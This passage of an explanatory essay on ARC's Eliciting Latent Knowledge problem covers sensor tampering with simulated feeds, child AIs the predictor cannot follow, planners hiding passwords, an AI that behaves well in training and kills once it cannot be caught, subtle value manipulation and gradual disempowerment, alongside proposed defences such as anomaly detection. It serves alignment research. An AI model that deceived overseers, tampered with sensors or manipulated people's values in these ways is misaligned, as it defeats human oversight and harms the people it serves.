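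This approach also depends on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* explains the reason for relying on a human teacher, which is that people may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. That is plausible for a familiar kind of factory. If an AI needs to design something no person could, human behaviour provides very few useful plans to choose from. A base distribution produced by another AI would include more useful plans, but nobody would know how many of its plans were harmful, so a limit of ten times its risk would also be unknown.

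Milder selection isn't always safer, either. Wachi and colleagues tested a method that, like a quantilizer, limits how far the final choice can move from the replies that passed the filter. It greatly reduced safety hacking in their simulation, but with Skywork as the reward model it chose unsafe replies 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for simply taking the best of 256. Skywork's highest-scoring replies were safer than its average ones, so limiting the selection lost some of that benefit. An owner would need to know whether harmful plans tend to score higher before choosing between the two methods. When nobody knows which plans are harmful, the quantilizer's bound at least limits the damage if harmful plans do score higher.

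## Dangers the reporter's model does not contain

Better questions would have exposed most of those harmful factories, because the predictor had modeled what they would do. In 2022 Adam Shimi, writing up joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, described plans whose harm the predictor never infers. A direct translator may give the wrong answer to a clear question about such a plan, even though the plan contains everything needed to answer it.

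### The predictor stops following the diamond

In the first case, a plan begins by cutting the vault's sensors off from the room. From then on, the sensors receive a simulated scene that matches what they would have shown if the vault had done nothing, so nobody can detect the change through them. Anything may happen next, as long as the plan never restores the real signal.

Suppose one such plan leaves the diamond on its pedestal after the switch, and another lets a thief take it. A direct translator may not tell the two plans apart, though the owner would expect it to, because the predictor only has to forecast the sensors, and after the switch nothing in the room affects them. The predictor can save computation by no longer tracking the real diamond. It still has to forecast pictures of a diamond sitting undisturbed in a vault, so it reuses its existing representation of such a diamond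 for the simulated one.

| | The diamond stays | A thief takes it |
|---|---|---|
| What the sensors show | A diamond | A diamond |
| "Is the diamond in the vault?" (predictor that tracks everything) | Yes | No |
| "Is the diamond in the vault?" (economical predictor) | Yes | Yes |
| "Have the sensors been replaced?" (economical predictor) | Yes | Yes |

The economical predictor makes perfect forecasts with less work. Shimi did not claim that real predictors would probably work this way, but ARC wants a method that succeeds however the predictor works.

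By ARC's standard, the wrong answer, "yes," is not dishonest, because the diamond's position no longer affects the forecasts and so the predictor doesn't "know" it. But "yes" is a doubtful translation. Once the representation stands for a simulated diamond, a careful translator should answer that it has no information about the real one. That answer wouldn't reveal the theft, but it would at least put the owner on guard. Shimi's argument depends on the translator still treating the representation as standing for the real diamond.

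The owner can get a useful answer by asking whether the sensors have been replaced. The predictor has to represent this, because its shortcut works only if the real signal never returns. If the plan reconnected the cameras an hour later, the predictor would have to work out what they would show. The answer doesn't distinguish the harmless plan from the theft, but the owner can reject both.

### An AI that the predictor cannot follow

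In the second case, the plan builds a child AI more capable than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what the child will do, but it can foresee that the sensors will show the same undisturbed vault whatever happens. Shimi compared this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. Most people couldn't predict his next move, but they could predict that they would lose.

The child AI might guard the diamond, or steal it and feed the sensors a simulated scene. Since the forecast is the same either way, a predictor that avoids unnecessary computation may not work out which will happen. If the owner asks whether the sensors have been replaced, the translator may find only the representation of an ordinary vault and answer no. Shimi was less sure of this step than of the first case, but he thought it plausible. The owner would then need to ask a different question, such as "Does this plan build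 an AI that could tamper with the sensors?"

The owner began with a question about a diamond, then had to ask about the sensors, and now has to ask about the construction of AIs. A subtler plan might require another question. Shimi acknowledged that in every example some question seemed to reveal what was wrong, so he had not shown that the problem was impossible to solve. He worried that an owner who wanted a guarantee would have to know every such question in advance.

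Two steps are weak evidence that the series never ends. In both cases, the question that works is about the last important event before the predictor stopped tracking the room. A predictor can safely stop tracking the room only if it has concluded that later events won't change what the sensors show, and that conclusion is part of what it knows. An owner could therefore ask why the camera will show a diamond, just as ARC would ask why people on camera look normal. An honest reporter could not give the ordinary explanation for either plan, so this one question might replace the whole series.

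ARC later developed a related idea that doesn't depend on choosing the right question. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a strategy with two steps:

1. On training examples without sensor tampering, find the normal reason, π, why the forecasts show a diamond that has stayed in the vault.
2. For each new plan, test whether π still explains the forecast or something different is happening.

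The Alignment Research Center has also looked for methods that use only the fact that tampering works by a different mechanism from the normal one, as *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains. If such a method worked, nobody would need to list the possible mechanisms in advance. A simulated scene, a child AI and a trick nobody had thought of would all count as departures from the normal mechanism.

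The economical predictor would be a demanding test because it produces the picture of a diamond from the same internal representation in normal and tampered cases, so a check of that last step would find nothing unusual. The cases differ earlier in the computation. The representation normally stays the same because nobody has touched the diamond, but in the tampered case it stays the same because the predictor has reused it for the simulated one. The explanation π would have to reach back far enough to include this difference.

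### Whether an AI can exploit what it does not know

Rohin Shah replied to Shimi that the examples did not show how disaster would follow. He argued that an honest AI may be wrong about things it doesn't know, but it can't use those things against people either, so it couldn't secretly plan a theft that it didn't know would happen. He also asked how the child AI had been built, and why the first AI had not applied the same safety methods to it.

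This is a good reply to fears of deliberate betrayal, but the owner can also lose the diamond through neglect. If the predictor has stopped tracking the diamond, the vault cannot use its predictions to choose actions that would protect the diamond, and an ordinary thief can steal it. A search through many plans could also select one that allows the theft because it has some unrelated benefit, even though nothing in the system represents the theft.

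Shah's question about the child AI suggests that the owner could reject any plan that creates a powerful AI without its own honest reporter. If the predictor couldn't follow the child, people could question the child directly. This would stop the regress as long as the elicitation method also worked on more capable AIs and the predictor recognised when a plan would create one. It would not help with an AI that somebody else built.

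Christiano and colleagues consider a similar difficulty with a hostile AI that is more sophisticated than the owner's. They think the owner's AI can most likely reason in general terms about what its opponent is trying to achieve, but can't follow its particular plans. General reasoning about the child AI may likewise show that it could deceive the sensors, and an honest reporter could pass that on. But this reasoning would not show whether the child will deceive them.

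Shimi replied to Shah that he had treated the planner and the predictor as separate. The planner could prepare a betrayal that the predictor had no information about, because the predictor did not need that information for its forecasts. Shah's principle may be true of each part, but an honest reporter attached only to the predictor could not reveal the betrayal.

### A reporter that shares the planner's knowledge

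Shah had been imagining a different design, in which one network does most of its computation in shared layers. Three small output sections, called heads, use the results:

- The predictor head forecasts what will happen, and learns from recorded data.
- The planner head chooses actions, and learns from people's feedback.
- The reporter head answers questions, and learns through whatever method solves ELK.

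The planner head proposes the next action based on the actions taken so far. People use the reporter to find out what the proposed action would probably lead to, and their ratings train the planner. Shah hoped that nearly all the relevant knowledge would be in the shared layers, where the reporter could reach it. For extra assurance, developers could feed the planner head's weights, internal activity or outputs into the reporter.

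This changes Shimi's first case. A planner that used a simulated scene to hide a theft would need to track the real diamond to steal it. If the shared layers did the tracking, the reporter could answer that the diamond was gone, even though the predictor head no longer needed that information.

Shimi accepted that his examples would not really apply to such a system. He now said his argument showed that ELK is hard without access to the planner, and pointed out that ARC's report had not stated access as a requirement. In his view, people would have to make sure they could always train or observe the planner, or else deal with the regress of questions. Getting that access would depend on the AI's design and on how early the people responsible for alignment became involved.

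ARC had partly anticipated the point in its footnotes. Christiano and colleagues use a brute-force search as the planner for simplicity, but note that a more realistic planner might include other learned models, and that they would then care about eliciting knowledge from each of them. They also say that the problem carries over almost unchanged to agents that learn to act without a separate predictor. But they did not think a learned planner fundamentally changed the problem, whereas Shah thought that in the worst case a separate planner made good oversight look hopeless.

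### Easy to commit and hard to detect

Shah compared the separate planner to a plagiarist. Suppose people reward an AI for painting original pictures, and it copies an obscure painting. The AI needs to know only that one painting, but a judge who sees only the result may have to compare it with every painting the AI could have copied. The judge could check the record if the AI looked up the original in an external memory, but would need a way to find the evidence in the AI's weights if it had memorised the painting during training.

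A planner has information about how and why it chose a sequence of actions, while the predictor receives only the sequence. This may let the planner choose harmful actions whose predicted outcome looks good.

Even a very intelligent predictor may fail to notice a danger. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an overseer can fail to judge the work of a less intelligent agent, because the agent may have had a thought that the overseer didn't. In one example, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and shows only part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but the solutions it finds may not match the part it was shown, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to any complete solution.

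Another example uses a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. SHA-256, for instance, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose a plan for the vault installs a lock that opens for any password whose SHA-256 string is y. The planner could have chosen y at random, and then nobody would know a password. Or it could have picked a random 128-bit password x first and calculated y from it.

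The predictor sees the same kind of string either way. To check every possible 128-bit password, it would have to make

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts,

which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts per second. If the reporter could read x from the planner, one calculation would show that the planner could open the lock.

Shah suspected that ARC had something like this in mind. As he understood ARC's view, an overseer would in theory have to search an exponentially large number of computations that the planner might have performed. In practice, shared weights or access to the planner's internal activity would give the overseer hints about which computation took place. He warned that his account of ARC's thinking was probably somewhat wrong.

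The reporter can't always rely on the planner's own explanations. The Sudoku solver can prove its honesty by showing the complete solution, and training can reward it for doing so. But Arbital describes an overseer who wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An agent that hid nothing has no short proof of that, although one that hid a message could prove that it had. Similarly, in the lock example, a planner that chose y at random can't easily prove that it has no password. The reporter therefore has to be able to read the planner whether or not the planner cooperates.

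How much access it needs depends on the design:

| Kind of planner | What it may know that the predictor doesn't | What the reporter needs to read |
|---|---|---|
| A search that tries plans and scores them using the predictor | Nothing about the world | The predictor |
| A small head on shared layers | Only what the head works out for itself | The shared layers, and preferably the head |
| A separate learned model that people can inspect | How and why it chose the plan | The predictor and the planner |
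| A separate model that people can't inspect | How and why it chose the plan | The planner, but it has no access |

The plagiarism argument doesn't apply to the first row, which describes the SmartVault as ARC presents it. It applies once developers replace the brute-force search with a system that has learned to plan. They probably would, since nobody could try every sequence of actions in a complicated world.

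Access also doesn't guarantee that the reporter can translate what it reads into human terms. A separate planner may have its own world model, which would need its own translation. The planner or predictor might also create further models as it works. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that identifies the objects in a scene and then trains a special-purpose model to simulate them. That inner model may contain information found nowhere else, and it may be different for every scene. The reporter would need to learn a new translation each time, and might instead learn to answer as a person would.

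ARC had three tentative ideas for this problem. Developers could find the inner model and let people apply the elicitation method to it directly. They could require the AI to supply evidence that an answer came from a sound method. Or they could look for a method that works on inner models unchanged. ARC had very little idea how hard the problem would be. It expected that the practical methods it could recommend in 2021 would almost certainly fail on large enough models that did this kind of optimisation internally.

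### Good behaviour in training and harm afterwards

People may end up with a dangerous AI even if they have full access to the planner during training. The last step of ARC's plan for Cakey is to train a new AI on scores based on honest answers. Christiano and colleagues say this step could produce an AI that behaves well in training but catastrophically after deployment, even if the rest of the plan worked perfectly.

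Researchers distinguish outer alignment (whether the reward is a good one) from inner alignment (whether the trained AI pursues that reward). Narrow elicitation mainly helps with outer alignment. An AI that wants power can still earn a perfect score on a good reward by cooperating while people are testing it.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu gave the example of an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. During training the answer is always no, so it kills nobody. In use, it eventually meets a situation where the answer is yes. Its training record would not distinguish it from a safe AI. If an AI caused no deaths in 10,000 independent tests, we could normally be 95 per cent confident that it would cause them in fewer than about 0.03 per cent of cases, but only in situations like those tested, and this AI would kill only in situations unlike them.

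Honest reporting could help just before such an AI acts. To decide whether it can get away with a killing, the AI has to predict what its action would do. Someone could ask a reporter that reads this prediction, "Will this action kill anyone?" The question is about an outcome, so answering it doesn't require deciding what the AI is "trying" to do. But this protects people only if someone asks about every dangerous action in time to stop it, and it leaves the AI's goal unchanged.

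ARC hopes that a solution to ELK would also help with the goal. Rewards can't distinguish a well-intentioned AI from one that is pretending, just as labelled answers can't distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think both problems call for a way to make training favour the honest system. They also suggest avoiding the problem of a pretending AI by not training the agent and instead extracting what it would have learned, as with Cakey. In this method, called imitative generalization, developers would search for the changes to people's picture of the world that most improved their predictions.

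Mechanistic anomaly detection could also flag a change in the reasons behind the AI's good behaviour, a use Xu discussed in the interview. The Alignment Research Center thinks its work on sensor tampering may also apply directly to AIs that cooperate until they can safely rebel. In Xu's example, nobody dies in training because the AI keeps concluding that it would be caught. Once it concludes that it would not be caught, that explanation no longer holds, and a detector could raise the alarm even if the AI had been scheming from the start.

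All of these methods depend on the AI computing something that reveals the danger, so they may not help if the AI wrongly expects a new drug to be harmless.

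## Whether people's judgment can be trusted when manipulation goes unseen

Even if the reporter can read everything the AI knows and the owner asks good questions about every plan, the sufficiency argument still relies on people to work out later what they want. ARC acknowledges that someone could steer their conclusions without doing anything that narrow elicitation would expose. Christiano and colleagues call this subtle manipulation, meaning influence on people's later judgment that they could not recognise as manipulation before or after it happened.

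### Tiny machines and their effects

In his 2021 post on mismatched world models, Christiano imagines an AI whose plan involves building tiny machines that the people judging the plan have no concept of. The map c, which converts the AI's histories into human ones, leaves the machines out. In the human histories, people seem to be in charge, although the machines could easily overpower them and computers made of such machines control what happens. Even a direct translator may therefore give the wrong answer to "Are we in control?"

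Christiano first expected unseen manipulation to be a severe problem. He later decided it was probably manageable, because events that people can't understand matter only if they have consequences that people can understand. To corrupt people's thinking, machines have to change something that people can describe.

In his example, the machines slightly bias events in people's neurons so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips, which stand for any goal that people would reject today. Each event looks random to people. But an AI that knows which way each event pushes could examine the whole series and find that it leans towards paperclips. Anyone who trusted their own thinking because they assumed the events were random would then have a reason to stop trusting it, even without knowing how the machines work.

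Even a small bias would show up in a long series of events, but only to someone who knew which way each event pushed. Suppose events would normally push towards paperclips half the time, and the machines raise this to 51 per cent. Over n events, chance alone varies the share with a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √n. For 62,500 events, that is 0.2 percentage points, so a bias of one point is five standard deviations from the expected share. But only someone who can foresee the person's eventual conclusion can tell which way each event pushes, so the series looks random to everyone else.

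Christiano recognised that an AI might know about the tiny machines but look only a few weeks ahead, while the harm takes decades. He answered that an AI able to cause or prevent such harm must reason about the distant future at least in the abstract, and that people need an honest version of that reasoning. If computers made of the tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either simulate those computers or reason about what they will choose, and a reporter could then translate that simulation or reasoning.

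Christiano's principle shows that manipulation must have visible effects. The principle works well when people recognise those effects as bad. If the machines kill a woman or leave her hungry, the owner can reject the plan without knowing about the machines. But suppose the effect is that she thinks carefully for ten years and concludes that she was wrong about something important. People can describe this effect, but they can't tell from the description whether it is harmful, and they may mistake manipulation for learning. The owner can't reject every plan under which people change their minds, because careful thought ought to change some of them.

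ARC's report accepts that manipulation can go unseen. Its everyday example is a clever talker who leads someone into a position they wouldn't endorse. Its exotic example is a virus that completely changes a person's values over many years but has few noticeable effects at first. An owner who asked only about the infected person's situation tomorrow would hear that they had eaten and had not been shot, and could miss the virus.

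A narrow reporter doesn't have to expose a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand, because it may attribute the plan's effects to chance, as it could with Bob's random number. ARC doubts that the methods in its report could produce an ambitious reporter that would flag such influence, so it looks for a safeguard that doesn't require the AI to mention manipulation.

### Averaging over futures that look equally good

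Subtle manipulation is rare unless someone arranges it. Almost anything a person sees might change their later views a little, but very few things would lead them to one particular strange conclusion, and a manipulator has to search for those few. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what people would have concluded if they had seen something else.

In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible shows a man a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. Nobody examining those five years would notice anything wrong. Under the delegation scheme, in which people leave hard questions to their later selves, his verdict would count in favour of the paperclips, and his AI would have no reason to warn him about the advertisement.

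Before he saw it, though, he might have watched any of a large number of advertisements, and he had no strong preference among them. ARC would have the AI predict what he would conclude after each one and average the results. If N futures look equally good to him today, and U(hₑ, a) is the rating that his later self in future e gives to plan a, then

average verdict on a = (1/N) × Σ U(hₑ, a)

Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements, and only one of them turns viewers into paperclip makers. A viewer's later self rates the paperclip plan +1 if he approves of it and −1 if he doesn't. In the future that actually happens, the rating is +1. But the average over all 1,000 advertisements is (1 − 999) ÷ 1,000 = −0.998, so the AI rejects the plan. Nobody has to discover how the advertisement works, or even that a manipulator made it.

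The ratings need a limit. If the converted man could rate paperclips at +10,000, the average would be about +9, and one fanatic would outvote 999 ordinary people. The result also depends on how many of the futures contain the same influence:

| Advertisements, out of 1,000, that make the viewer want paperclips | Average verdict on the paperclip plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.998 |
| 100 | −0.8 |
| 500 | 0 |
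| 900 | +0.8 |

Averaging therefore protects people from an influence that someone had to search hard to find, but much less from one that works in most of the futures they might have had.

ARC hopes to use the same method against outside attackers. An attacker who chooses an advertisement for its effect five years later must be able to foresee that effect. If the owner's AI is equally capable, it can hopefully foresee the effect too, and see that people reject paperclips in most other futures. To compare these futures, it has to consider what the attacker might have done instead, as well as its own options.

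### The air people breathe

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own remedy. People have adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. Suppose small changes to its composition cause no obvious illness but slowly distort people's thinking. By the time the effects are large, people's concerns are so different from today's that an outside observer can't tell anything has gone wrong.

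If normal air is one of 1,000 mixtures that look equally good in advance, and the other 999 cause people to adopt the same mad project, the average verdict on that project is (999 − 1) ÷ 1,000 = +0.998. The same calculation that led to rejecting the paperclips now leads to accepting the mad project. In both cases, one future in 1,000 leads to an unusual conclusion, and the average doesn't show whether it is unusual because an advertisement manipulated the viewer or because people can think properly only in normal air.

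It doesn't help much if each mixture deranges people in a different way. Suppose the 999 deranged people approve or disapprove of a plan at random. Their ratings would mostly cancel out, but would still typically move the average by about 0.03, while the one sane person moves it by only 0.001.

ARC's fix is to treat the average as a presumption that other arguments can override. One argument is that a particular future most resembles the conditions people have adapted to. This favours normal air over the other 999 mixtures, but the average still applies to the paperclip advertisement because the other advertisements are just as familiar. ARC deliberately doesn't favour whatever would happen by default, since a manipulator may already have shaped it.

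The AI wouldn't need to know why unusual air makes people deranged. It could keep people and groups in familiar conditions where possible, shield them from some changes, or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. ARC expects fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because nobody is choosing the air to defeat that reasoning. ARC regards this problem as a general challenge of rapid technological change rather than part of alignment.

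Having an AI prefer the conditions people have adapted to seems right for air, but familiar conditions aren't always the best ones for thinking. For most of history hardly anyone could read, so an AI that strictly followed this rule would have counted literacy as a risk. A manipulator could also work through something familiar, such as a conversation with an old friend.

Another difficulty is that the average includes events that never happen. The delegation scheme already requires knowing what would happen under different actions the AI could take. It is much harder to say what would have happened if another agent, such as an attacker or a future copy of the AI, had chosen differently. ARC thinks this may well remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow elicitation.

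The answer depends on which alternatives count. Suppose the marketer tested thousands of advertisements and shortlisted ten, nine of which turn viewers into paperclip makers. If the AI averages over the shortlist, the verdict on paperclips is (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.8. If it averages over everything an ordinary advertiser might have shown, the verdict is close to −1. The second choice is clearly the sensible one here, but ARC has no general rule for selecting it. ARC calls the averaging idea its current best guess, plausible enough that researchers shouldn't reject an elicitation method merely because it can't recognise subtle manipulation.

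### When nobody intends to manipulate anyone

ARC treats the air example as a complication, but Wei Dai thinks the difficulty behind it is much more common. A program that classifies images may do well on ordinary photographs but make confident mistakes on unusual ones, or on ones altered slightly to fool it. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. He suspects that people judge sensibly in only a small share of the situations they could face, and that nobody knows exactly which ones.

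Even an AI that sincerely wants to help could put people in situations where their judgment can't be trusted. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral ideas can't keep up. It might offer pleasures that part of their motivation can't resist, like video games but much more addictive. If it searches for whatever people like most, it may in effect be searching for cases where their judgment fails. It could also produce a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument just because someone asked for help with a moral question.

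As an example, Dai describes a computer game that accidentally evolves a species of artificial creatures that seem sentient. Human instincts developed long before anyone faced such a question, so they may be no guide to whether shutting down the game would be wrong. Leaving it running isn't necessarily the cautious choice, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

In the discussion, one researcher replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and may notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Explicit reasoning has worked in settings very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to their training images. Another commenter trusted instinct more, because someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people may be kept from error by the feeling that so much killing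 must be wrong.

Dai suggested that instinct and reasoning should each check the other. He accepted that people might eventually reach correct judgments if they had enough time and friendly company, but he thought they could be wrong for a long time first, and that perhaps only a small fraction would reach them. Cults and conspiracy theories show that humans can already defeat both checks at once in other people. A powerful AI could search much harder for ways to do so.

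He also thought attackers had an advantage. Developers can train an AI to manipulate someone by checking whether the target has adopted the values they wanted. Training an AI to defend that person is harder because it requires distinguishing manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a good test for that. People could cut themselves off from all outside contact, but they would lose the conversations that help them grow wiser. Only someone certain that they already have the right values could do this without such a loss.

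Christiano agreed in the discussion that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating people's values. He disagreed mildly with Dai about how much attention the problem deserved compared with making AIs try to do what their users want.

One proposal is for AIs to follow what people would decide under ideal conditions, safe from pressures they aren't ready for. A critic pointed to the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he volunteered to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. A person kept in comfort might never learn what he learned. The proposal's defender answered that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views, once they knew how to have it safely. This is a good answer for imaginary people with unlimited time, but for real people it means that an AI following ARC's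 patch must sometimes let them leave familiar conditions, and must judge when they are ready.

### What conversations with AI do to people's views

Experiments can show how easily AI changes people's opinions and how long the changes last, though they can't yet show how it affects moral thinking over decades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

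The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had three weeks' notice, paid research time and the chance to win £1,000. In the first experiment, they moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. Most of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

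The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. People were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

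A narrow reporter could help a great deal with false claims, because questions such as whether a policy cut hospital waiting times are usually unambiguous. It would help less against an AI that persuaded people using only true statements. The AI could choose from thousands of these the ones that favour its side, and the reporter would confirm each one.

The researchers contacted people again five to ten months later (median ten). Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The conversations with the AI were much longer than the ten-second paperclip advertisement, yet about 85 per cent of their effect had gone within a year. This is evidence against anything like that advertisement, at least with current AI.

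But people may talk to an AI every day. If one conversation a month caused a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the effects added up, someone's views would move by about 46 points in two years. Nobody has shown that effects add up like this, and the person would probably hear opposing arguments too. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversation turns, is a step towards finding out. Each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI over four weeks, whereas earlier studies often measured opinions right after a single conversation. Four weeks is still much shorter than the years of reflection that ARC has in mind.

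The results also matter for ARC's remedy of averaging over the futures a person might have had, which works if manipulation succeeds in very few of them. The AI in these experiments beat its human rivals on all ten policy issues and in 45 of 49 groups of participants, and influence this general wouldn't be a rare exception among those futures. Averaging would cancel much of the influence if different AIs argued for different sides, but not if the few companies that build the best models all favoured the same side. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for.

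None of this shows that the people who changed their minds were wrong to do so, and some of them presumably learned something. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish learning from being steered. In its experiment, people discuss policy proposals with an AI. The changes in their views are then compared with those in earlier deliberative polls, where members of the public studied and debated the same proposals. The approach resembles ARC's patch because it uses judgment formed under trusted conditions as the standard. It can't supply a standard for questions that no group has yet had time to think through.

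### Looking for distorted judgment in everyday use

People in these experiments knew they were taking part in a study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at ordinary use instead. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

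About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential for false beliefs. In some of these, the AI repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

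The team also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written for them. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and no distorted value judgments.

That last result is weak evidence that people's values were safe. Users' real values seldom appear in a transcript, so the team relied on signs such as regret and resentment. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who regrets a decision may never return to the AI to mention it. A person whose values had changed completely would have no regret to express. By definition, people can't recognise subtle manipulation afterwards, so a method that depends on their recognising it will miss the cases that worry ARC.

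In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received positive ratings more often than average. Developers who train a model on such ratings could therefore encourage distortion unintentionally. ARC's picture of a manipulator who searches for a rare advertisement doesn't fit this case well, because here the search is ordinary training, which could push millions of conversations in the same direction. However, the study doesn't show how long any distortion lasts, and some users may have good reasons for wanting an AI to decide things for them.

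### Safe, prosperous and no longer in charge

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tries to take it from them. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need them. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep the public reasonably content. If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason weakens, and so does people's power to object.

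In the milder version of this future, people become richer while their share of economic power shrinks. As an illustration, suppose people direct 95 per cent of an economy's resources and AI systems direct the rest. The human part grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI part by 20 per cent:

| Year | Resources people direct | Resources AI systems direct | People's share | Is everyone fed, housed and healthy? |
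|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% | Yes |
| 10 | 128 | 31 | 80% | Yes |
| 20 | 172 | 192 | 47% | Yes |
| 30 | 231 | 1,187 | 16% | Yes |
| 40 | 310 | 7,349 | 4% | Yes |

After 40 years people have more than three times as much as they started with, and an owner who asked only about food, housing and health would have heard nothing but good news. But people would also have lost nearly all their ability to decide what happens next, which the sufficiency argument needs them to keep. In the harsher version, AI systems eventually outbid people for land and energy, and the answers in the last column change to "no" when it may be too late to act.

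Culture could make people's loss of influence harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so ideas that badly harmed a community tended to disappear along with it. This limit weakens once AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves. People's preferences also come partly from their culture, so a culture made mainly by AI could lead people to welcome the loss.

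ARC's averaging remedy would be little use against this, because no attacker has singled out one future in 1,000. If competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to AI in nearly every future that looks good today, people may come to approve of the result in nearly all of them, and their average judgment would be favorable too. ARC's patch does better, since a world in which human work is worthless is very different from the conditions people have adapted to. But an AI that tried to preserve those conditions would have to hold back much of the economy while its rivals did not.

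*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, is sceptical that all of humanity could lose power this way if people had solved alignment. Wages might disappear, but people would still own companies and land, and AIs could invest on their behalf. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies could ask truthful AIs where events were heading, and would have strong selfish reasons to act on the answer. The reply estimates that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to AIs that really are aligned could be good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

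The point about truthful AIs applies especially to narrow elicitation, which would provide them. The table looks reassuring mainly because its last column is based on the wrong question. An owner could also ask what share of resources people will direct in 30 years, or whether datacentres would close if most adults voted to close them. Honest answers would reveal the decline long before anyone went hungry.

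Some questions about influence are harder to answer than they seem. One of the paper's authors pointed out that Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, although the king now has almost no say in how the government spends it. People might likewise own an economy on paper while institutions run by AI made all the decisions. Another participant in that discussion replied that English kings didn't lose their power so quietly, since one was beheaded and another deposed.

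Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism more generally. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and open conflict. People interpret what is happening to them and respond, so the trend could split, reverse or break off suddenly. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline like the one in the table. But he also expects that fear of advanced AI could seriously disrupt society before the technology itself does, and that disruption would make it hard for people to find the calm they need to work out what they value.

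A defender of the original argument used a simple model to explain why people might not act on a warning. Two teams of humans and AIs compete, and the stronger one survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender expects team A to win and its humans to lose control. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive, and argued that the people who own an organisation would refuse to give it away.

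The outcome depends on how far keeping humans in charge sets team B back, and on whether the setback keeps growing. Team B can easily tolerate a single loss of 1 per cent. If it falls another 1 per cent behind every week, it will have about 59 per cent of team A's power after a year and about half of 1 per cent after ten years. An honest reporter could forecast which of these would happen, but it couldn't prevent the setback. For that, team B would need an agreement with team A, or a government able to restrain them both.

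*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that the danger is most convincing in a scenario where AIs are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They stop caring about what happens in 20 years, and they prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the risks. Some companies still sell truthful AIs, but fewer and fewer people choose to use them, and most customers dismiss the warnings as attacks from a rival group.
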